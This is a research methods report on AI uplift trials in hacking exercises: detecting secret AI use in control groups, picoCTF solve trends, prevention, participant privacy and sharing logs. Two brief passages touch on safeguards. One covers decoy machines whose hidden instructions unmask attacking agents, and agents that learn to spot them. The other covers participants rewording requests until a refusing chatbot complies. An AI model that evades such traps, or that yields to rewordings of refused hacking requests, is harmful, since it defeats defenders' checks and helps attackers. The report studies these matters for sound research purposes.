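Even a little secret AI use matters when the estimated effect is small. If a tenth of the novices in Aguirre and colleagues' control group had secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, the true gain on the easiest attack chain would have been 20 points rather than the measured 18. RAND's summary doesn't describe how the researchers checked for secret use.

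A control participant might also use a better system than the one under test, such as the agent that Sperisen and colleagues ran on RAND's challenges. If a tenth of the control group in the example above used such an agent and all of those participants finished, the control group's completion rate would rise to 28% and the measured gain would fall to 12 points. The gain would shrink more than in the first calculation, even with only a third as many people breaking the rules.

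If researchers know what share of the control group secretly used AI, they can correct the estimate by dividing the measured gain by the share that didn't. In the first calculation, 14 / 0.70 gives the true 20 points. This works only if the secret users benefited as much from AI as the AI group did and the researchers have the right share. If they find only half of the secret users, they will divide by 0.85 and get 16.5 points.

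Paskov and colleagues report that some experts instead monitor control groups and remove violators. But people who are struggling may be the most tempted to use AI. Suppose a control group of 100 includes 30 people who secretly use AI and could not have finished without it. Of the other 70, 20 finish. Without the 30, the control group's completion rate is 20 of 70, or 29%, and the measured gain is 11 points, which is a worse estimate than before the violators were removed.

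### Signs of AI use and their innocent explanations

If a participant in the control group asks a chatbot on her own phone and types its commands by hand, the command log contains only correct commands and the study's network carries no chatbot traffic. Other participants who use AI leave more evidence, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

Pasted text is the best-supported sign of AI use, though the evidence comes from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 online participants questions about drones and privacy and recorded their keystrokes, pastes and browser tab switches. They found copying and pasting a relatively reliable way to detect AI use. But people seldom have a reason to paste their own opinion about drones, while hackers constantly paste commands from manuals, published exploits and their own notes. In a hacking trial, a paste is suspicious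 only if its text doesn't appear on any page the participant opened.

A novice who gets a long command right on the first try may have had help, or may have used the program before, as one student in the password-cracking histories possibly had. A skills test before the trial would make it easier to tell which, but wouldn't cover every tool.

Uniform phrasing might appear in participants' notes, reports or script comments. The survey answers that Xu and Malkin suspected were AI-generated were longer and more detailed than the rest. However, two participants whose scripts contain the same comments may have copied the same tutorial. AI-text detectors won't settle whether someone used AI, since earlier studies that Xu and Malkin cite found them unreliable even on longer texts.

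Nobody can type 20 commands in two seconds, but a script can run them, and a person can write that script without AI. A quick solution may come from someone who has solved a similar challenge. Hundreds of wrong flags in a minute also suggest automation, but a short program that guesses flags would produce the same record without AI.

Researchers can also set traps. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a survey question with white text that people couldn't see but software could read. Sixteen participants (1.6%) answered with "hazelnut", an irrelevant keyword from that text. Only 2 of the 16 had low scores on reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots, so the two methods' results mostly didn't match. The trap would work less well in a CTF, because hackers normally search web pages for hidden text.

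Traps for agents may also stop working as models improve. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoy computers whose hidden instructions trick an attacking agent into revealing itself, and notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Agents can also learn to recognise the decoys. One agent identified 97% of them when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without the list.

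### How a good detector accuses mostly innocent people

Suppose software combines these signs and catches 90% of the people who secretly use AI, while wrongly flagging 10% of those who don't. In a control group of 200 where 10 people (5%) use AI, it flags 9 of them and 19 of the other 190, so about two thirds of the people it flags didn't use AI.

If 60 of the 200 used AI, the same software would flag 54 of them and only 14 honest people. So the reliability of an accusation depends on how common secret use is, which researchers don't know beforehand. Xu and Malkin's estimates ranged from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a website for recruiting people for studies, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They had no independent record of who had used AI, and call their methods "not definitive".

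Excluding everyone flagged could do more harm than the secret use itself. Experienced hackers who paste their own commands and make few mistakes are likely to be among those falsely flagged. In an extreme case, all 19 honest people flagged would have finished the challenge. If 38 of the 190 honest participants finished (20%), excluding these 19 would leave 19 finishers among 171 people, or 11%. A true gain of 20 percentage points would then appear to be about 29.

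The software is more useful for estimating how many people used AI than for identifying them. It flagged 28 of the 200, or 14%, and the researchers can correct that share using its known error rates:

```
share using AI = (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%
```

With 200 people, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true share could be from zero to 11%. That range is wide, but it limits how far off the uplift estimate could be, and researchers don't have to accuse anyone.

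Researchers can measure the error rates only on people whose AI use they already know. Xu and Malkin tried this in a pilot that randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use AI or not. The volunteers behaved differently from online participants. For example, they didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some pasted in multi-paragraph AI replies without shortening them. People who have permission to use AI have no reason to hide it, so software tested on them will probably miss a larger share of the people who do hide it.

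### Six years of picoCTF

Large collections of logs can show that competitors as a group have changed, even when the logs can't show who used AI. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of records from picoCTF, an online competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for school and university students and independent learners. The 2026 competition had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams.

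| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first solve of hard challenges | 309 minutes (2021) | 29 minutes |
| Median time to first solve of hard challenges | About 40 minutes (2024 and 2025) | 5 minutes |
| Solve rate for hard challenges, whole field | 5–7% | Above 18% |
| Solve rate for hard challenges, teams ranked 6–50 | 71–92% | 100% |
| Active first-time participants who solved a hard challenge | 20–26% (2021, 2023 and 2024) | Nearly half |

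The times to first solve are the most striking numbers but the weakest evidence of a widespread change. Each is measured from the start of the competition to the first solve of a challenge, so it reflects the fastest team rather than a typical one. A single team with a good agent could have set most of the times in 2026. The rise in solve rates is stronger evidence because it requires many teams to have improved.

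Kearns and colleagues did not observe which tools individuals used to solve challenges. They consider AI the most plausible main cause, partly because the other explanations fit the records less well. Leaked solutions, for instance, usually produce a delayed burst of solves among weaker participants, whereas in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the competition opened.

The competition was also shorter in 2025 and 2026, at 10 days instead of the 14 days it lasted until 2024. This can't explain the rise in solve rates, since less time should mean fewer solves, and solving was much slower in 2025, when the competition was the same length as in 2026.

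New challenges are harder to rule out as a cause. Kearns and colleagues argue that the 2026 challenges were as difficult as earlier ones, since they used kinds of vulnerability that had once taken competitors days. But two challenges with the same kind of vulnerability can differ greatly in difficulty. In a new blockchain category, the two hard challenges had 950 and 1,022 solves, not far below the 1,144 and 1,344 for the two medium ones. AI may have narrowed the difference, or the hard challenges may not have been much harder. To find out, the organisers could give the 2026 challenges to supervised students who have no access to AI and haven't seen them before.

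The researchers also fail to rule out an influx of talented newcomers. They argue that this would have raised everyone's performance, whereas returning competitors improved less often than before. Of those whose second competition came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But percentiles are relative to the field, so stronger newcomers would lower returning competitors' percentiles even if the returning competitors' own skill hadn't changed. Talent alone still seems unlikely to explain the results of American school teams, half of which solved a hard challenge in 2026, up from about a fifth the year before.

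The most direct evidence of AI use comes from a smaller set of logs, which the researchers describe as preliminary. Some participants' accounts scanned ports automatically, ran scripted interactions with the challenges, and submitted wrong flags faster than a person could. Several people contacted the organisers, some to contest a disqualification, and explained that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them without checking. Without these messages, the logs would have shown that the submissions were automated, but not whether an agent or an ordinary script had made them.

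For uplift researchers, picoCTF is a warning that a control group working unsupervised at home may contain many AI users, and that its results may resemble those of a strong unaided group.

The figures from Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition at least separate the self-selected AI teams from the human-only teams, but they come from a company that sells cybersecurity training. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that top AI teams solved 27% of challenges and top human teams 16%. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human counterparts, and attributes this to a lack of skill in supervising the agents. But a team that ranks low despite having an agent is probably weaker than one that ranks equally low without an agent, so the AI teams might have been even slower without AI.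 Any secret AI use among the "human-only" teams would also make the differences too small.

### Prevention

Researchers avoid most of these problems if control participants can't reach an AI system. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the two groups worked in separate spaces, on laptops and phones that the researchers provided. The researchers blocked chatbots, email, messaging apps and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions.

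Four control participants still admitted to using AI, in up to a quarter of their sessions. They left the laboratory after four hours each day, so they may have used it at home. A hacking trial held in one supervised day would remove that opportunity.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) took weaker precautions, telling control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study's platform recorded every request to its own models, but the researchers acknowledge that participants could have used AI elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Without a bonus, participants have less reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard. Paskov and colleagues describe the same trade-off, noting that rewards that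 imitate a real attacker's motivation also encourage the control group to break the rules.

A stricter option is to cut off the internet completely. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of trust in a security chatbot, did this by connecting participants through a local router. In an uplift trial, this would also take away the control group's search engine, so the measured gain would include the value of looking things up.

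Filters have an extra weakness in a hacking trial because participants may know how to get around them. It would be safer to give each person one machine for the attack, connected only to the sandbox, and a separate, locked-down machine for browsing. Participants could still copy text between the machines through a monitored clipboard. Personal phones would have to stay outside the room.

Asking people not to use AI is easier. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, but AI use was already rare on Prolific, so the request may have made little difference. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered answer quality.

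Filters can't stop someone in the AI group from telling a control participant what the chatbot suggested. The control participant then benefits from AI without using it, and no software could detect this from the commands. Paskov's interviewees suggest scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting participants who are unlikely to meet.

Some of these experts also recommend an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without a penalty. People may still lie, but they have less reason to if their pay is already safe. The filter's logs provide another check by listing blocked requests to AI services. However, a browser or search page may contact an AI service without the user asking, so a blocked request doesn't prove that someone tried to cheat.

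*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, recommends that evaluators describe their measures against such violations. A hacking trial could also publish how many participants admitted to violations and how many requests were blocked. Its main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group. Separately, it should report corrected estimates for several plausible rates of secret use.

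## How are participants protected, and can the logs be shared?

The recordings that help researchers detect secret AI use also capture things participants never meant to share. How much they capture depends on the type of recorder.

### What each record can expose

Most lines in a command log are commands like `ls` and `nmap 10.1.5.9`, but people also type names and logins out of habit. Someone connecting to a machine may enter their own university username instead of the one supplied for the exercise. Someone else may type a password before the password prompt appears, and the log then stores it as a command. The Masaryk logger does not record passwords typed at a program's own prompt, which makes analysis harder but helps protect privacy.

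A keystroke logger also captures any passwords that participants type. If a participant logs in to their email on the study's machine, the researchers will have the email password. A clipboard recorder can pick up a password copied from a password manager.

Chat logs can be more personal than command logs because people explain themselves to a chatbot. A participant might mention that he failed a networking course, or paste in a configuration file from his job and ask whether the same attack would work there. Uplift researchers still need the chat logs.

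Even after names are removed, participants might be identifiable from how they type and which commands they use. Typing rhythm is distinctive enough that some security products use it to check who is logging in. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) describes CTF data in which the keystroke files list every keypress in order but without times. However, the dataset also includes video of each participant's screen, where an analyst could see when the letters appear. Command habits are also distinctive, and security software has long used them to detect when a stranger is using someone's account. Such software normally learns from far more commands than the 89 that an average Masaryk trainee typed, so identifying a stranger from one session would be difficult, though a colleague who already knows the person's habits might manage it.

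### What the Masaryk researchers did

Švábenský and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their toolset study by collecting little data. All trainees had the same generic usernames on the sandbox machines. The sandboxes were isolated, and the toolset neither recorded nor accessed anything on the trainees' own computers. Trainees attended voluntarily and without payment, gave informed consent to anonymised data collection, and could stop at any time.

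The university's ethics committee granted the study a waiver because the researchers did not intentionally collect personal information. After the sessions, the researchers read through the commands for anything personal that trainees had typed and anonymised what they found, including one student's real university login.

One login among 50 trainees is a small leak, but it happened even though the study was designed to collect no personal data. At the same rate, a dataset of 275 trainees would contain five or six such leaks. At five seconds per command, someone could read all 4,439 commands from these sessions in about six hours. Chats and keystrokes would take much longer, so a researcher could first use software to search them for every participant's name, email address and usual username. The search has to happen before the researcher destroys the list of participants. It won't find the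 name of a participant's employer or friend, so someone still has to read the chats before publication.

An uplift experiment that records chats and skill tests would probably not qualify for a waiver. Beltz and colleagues report that the GAMBiT project, which logged hackers' keystrokes and tested their personalities, obtained approval from Virginia Tech's review board.

### Anonymous or pseudonymous?

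The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Data are anonymous, and outside the regulation, if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Data are pseudonymous if a code replaces the name but someone with additional information, such as a list of codes and names, can still identify the person. A researcher who holds both the data and the list is still handling personal data, so the rules on security, access and deletion apply.

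Suppose a researcher keeps a list showing that Tomas used sandbox 27. The commands from that sandbox are pseudonymous as long as the list exists, even if it is in a safe. Destroying the list may make the commands anonymous, if nothing else links them to Tomas.

After an uplift researcher uses the list to link each person's commands to a skill test and questionnaire, the combined records can identify people even without the list. For GAMBiT, IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* describes a spreadsheet, organised by participant, that combines screening answers, skills scores, demographics, psychological tests and command logs. Only 2 of the 61 participants were women. If the spreadsheet gives each person's sex, a colleague who knows that a particular woman took part can narrow her record down to two rows.

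Nationality makes participants even easier to identify. Beltz and colleagues report that 22 of the participants came from 15 places other than India and the United States, so at least eight of them were the only participant from their country. Hacking was the main source of income for 28 of the 61 participants. If someone recognised one of them in a log that showed an hour wasted on the wrong username, it could hurt their income as well as embarrass them.

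A common safeguard is to publish only characteristics that several participants share. Researchers could replace exact ages with ranges and countries with continents, and leave out sex if the analysis doesn't need it. An uplift analysis usually needs only each participant's group and skill tier.

The catalogue entry *Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2023) states that the command data published by the Masaryk researchers "cannot be linked to specific individuals". That is plausible for commands alone if nobody kept a list of who used which sandbox. It is less clear for a second Masaryk dataset, which Ošlejšek and colleagues describe as anonymised, because its files include the number that the training platform gave each user. If the university's accounts still connect that number to a student, university staff could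 identify who typed the commands.

An outsider couldn't do this, which can make a legal difference in Europe. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymous data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them, because some recipients may have no realistic way to identify the people in them. The same file might therefore be personal data for the university but not for a stranger who downloads it. But anyone can download an open dataset, including the participants' classmates. One of Ošlejšek's exercises took place in a supervised session on 4 May 2022, and a classmate who remembers who finished first could look for that person's log.

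### Consent in an uplift experiment

A consent form should name every recorder in words participants will understand. "We record every key you press, including passwords" is clearer than "we collect interaction data". The form should also explain who will read the chats, how long the researchers will keep each kind of record, and what they intend to publish.

Researchers can withhold some of the study design from participants if the ethics committee agrees. The GAMBiT participants didn't know which deceptions the network contained or whether they were in a group with planted triggers. Participants in an uplift experiment will know whether they have a chatbot, but they don't need to know that the researchers are counting failed logins.

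Asking participants separately for permission to record and permission to share is fairer, but it makes replication harder. If 15 of 150 participants refuse to share, other researchers can't reproduce the published result exactly. If those 15 are mostly people who did badly, the shared data will also make the participants look more skilled than they were. GAMBiT avoided these problems by having every participant acknowledge that the researchers would share de-identified data. As a compromise, researchers could require every participant to agree to share a short summary of their progress, but let them choose whether to share their commands and chats.

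Withdrawal also gets harder with time. Where researchers rely on consent, the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time. But once the researchers have destroyed the list of names, they can't tell whose records to delete, and after publication they can't recall copies others have downloaded. The page for the Masaryk commands, *Dataset* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2023), still links to three earlier versions, so deleting someone's commands from only the latest version would leave them in the others. The consent form should therefore give the date on which the researchers will destroy the list, and they should publish nothing before then.

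Deleting the results of people who withdraw can also bias the trial, because those who failed may be more likely to withdraw. Researchers can ask them for permission to keep at least a record of their group and the last stage they reached.

The company that runs the AI system may keep its own copy of the chats, and the researchers can't delete that copy. They should give participants accounts that belong to the study, negotiate a short retention period and a ban on training with the chats, and name the company in the consent form. They should also warn the company beforehand, since it may mistake participants' hacking questions for misuse and ban the accounts. Running an openly available model on the researchers' own machines keeps the chats away from outside companies, but the experiment would then test a different system from the one attackers may use.

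Participants also need to know what will happen if they attack something outside the sandbox. Some Masaryk trainees tried to scan outside addresses. Participants using a chatbot may also forget to replace a sample address in its command that belongs to a real organisation. Blocking all traffic from the attack machine to the internet prevents most such accidents.

GAMBiT also declared four networks and one address off limits inside its simulated environment. Firewall rules and monitoring software automatically detected and logged violations. But one of the forbidden networks contained the participants' starting machine. A rule that flagged all traffic there could have flagged ordinary work, so a person should check an alert before accusing anyone of a violation.

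If an attack reaches a real system, the researchers should stop the session and inform the system's owner. They may have to give the logs to the police, so they can't promise complete confidentiality in the consent form. They can use the form to assure participants that they will still be paid if they report an honest mistake, which gives participants less reason to hide one.

### The published datasets

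*Dataset of Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (2021) describes the first version of the Masaryk dataset, which contains 13,446 commands from 175 participants in 27 training sessions. A later version had 21,762 commands from 275 participants, or 21,459 after the researchers removed 303 invalid or duplicate records. Anyone may use the data freely. The compressed file is 412 kilobytes.

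Ošlejšek's dataset adds the platform's records of hints, solutions and flags. Its abstract gives 94 participants, but the averages in the text are consistent only with 100. The exercises ran in May 2022 and from 5 November to 1 December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so almost none of these students could have used it. A similar dataset would be hard to collect now that chatbots are so easy to access. Researchers could use this one to check whether a supposedly unaided group works the way students did before chatbots, though it can't replace a randomised control group.

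The datasets from ReSCIND, IARPA's programme on attackers' biases, are much larger and more personal. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists studies by several teams, including hacking contests at security conferences in Thailand, Italy and Argentina that also collected physiological data. (It gives 22 participants for the third GAMBiT experiment, not 20, which would explain why the project's total is sometimes 59 and sometimes 61.)

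Access terms vary within the programme. For the first GAMBiT experiment, IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* originally directed researchers to a named contact. The later sheet links to IEEE DataPort, an online archive for research data. Beltz and colleagues ask users to follow the archive's terms and any requirements their own ethics boards set. They supply the network captures from the last two experiments only on request because of their size, not their sensitivity.

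The 1.3-terabyte ReSCIND CTF dataset contains keypresses, screen video, submitted flags and psychological measures from 26 people, but its link on IEEE DataPort is labelled open access. Participants couldn't reach the internet from the exercise network, so the recordings are less likely to include their email or private browsing. Participants in an uplift experiment that allows web searches wouldn't have that protection.

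### Should researchers release the logs?

The best argument for releasing the logs is that many results depend on the analyst's choices, such as how to define a dead end, and other researchers can test those choices only if they have the commands. Organising enough training sessions to collect the data also takes a lot of equipment and work, which is partly why Ošlejšek and colleagues published theirs. Someone with a better method for labelling stages could apply it to old logs without recruiting new participants.

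Researchers have to weigh this against the risk to participants and the risk that the logs help attackers. The second risk is easy to exaggerate for classroom exercises, which use well-known attacks on deliberately vulnerable machines. Ošlejšek and colleagues included the expected solutions with their data, and IARPA released the intended attack paths for its CTF. Commands from real intrusions are also public. *A 4-month dataset of interactive SSH honeypot logs and command payloads* (Boiko and Niiakyi, 2026) describes 145,425 events from a decoy system, including the commands attackers entered after logging in.

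Logs from an uplift experiment could be more useful to an attacker. When an AI system refuses a request, as it often did in the RAND trial, participants can reword it and try again. A published chat log would show which rewordings worked. Researchers should report those rewordings to the AI company and remove them from any public version of the log, at least until the company has fixed the problem.

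The logs could also help train hacking agents, because a record of commands and output that ends in a correct flag is a ready-made example of a successful attack. Beltz and colleagues suggest using the GAMBiT data to train software that predicts an attacker's next command. Defenders could use such predictions to prepare for that command, but attackers could also use them to decide what to do next.

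Human logs would add more to an agent's training on challenges that people can solve but agents can't. Agents can already solve RAND's challenges so cheaply that a developer could produce many successful traces of those attacks without human logs. Before releasing a log, researchers could run current agents on the challenge several times. If the agents solve it unaided, publishing a human solution would add little to what they can already do. Otherwise, the researchers can keep the log restricted and repeat the test with newer agents.

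Publishing even harmless solutions can spoil a later experiment, because future models may learn them during training and solve the challenges from memory. Sharing the logs helps others repeat the analysis but can prevent them from repeating the experiment with a newer model. Researchers who plan another round should wait to publish the logs until they have finished with the challenges.

They can still publish less detailed data in the meantime:

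| Published data | What others can check | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings, including chats and video | Nearly the whole analysis | Identities, private remarks, attack methods |
| Full commands without names or dates | Stage labels, retries and many dead ends | Working style, attack methods |
| Tool names without options or addresses | Order and timing of tools | Some of the working style |
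| One row per participant and stage | Uplift and finishing times | An unusual finishing time |

If the researchers shared only tool names, readers couldn't see that Mira had scanned the wrong machine. With one row per participant and stage, others can recalculate how many people in each group broke into the first machine, but they can't check whether the researchers put the boundary between stages in the right place. The researchers could help by also publishing the labelling rules and a small set of commands they have checked for sensitive material.

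Researchers can control access to the full logs. IMPACT, a repository for cybersecurity data, required researchers to apply for an account and then request each category of data. According to IMPACT's manual, anyone who changed organisations had to reapply for both the account and the data. This makes it harder for people to keep using a dataset after moving from a university to a company with different aims, but someone has to review applications for as long as the data exist.

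In a stricter arrangement, outside researchers send their analysis code to the data's owner, who runs it and returns only the results. They could write the code using a few invented records in the same format. This arrangement protects participants better than sending out copies of the logs, but makes it harder for researchers to notice something unexpected in them. For most uplift experiments, it would be reasonable to publish the stage-level rows and analysis code with the results, and keep the commands and chats under controlled access.
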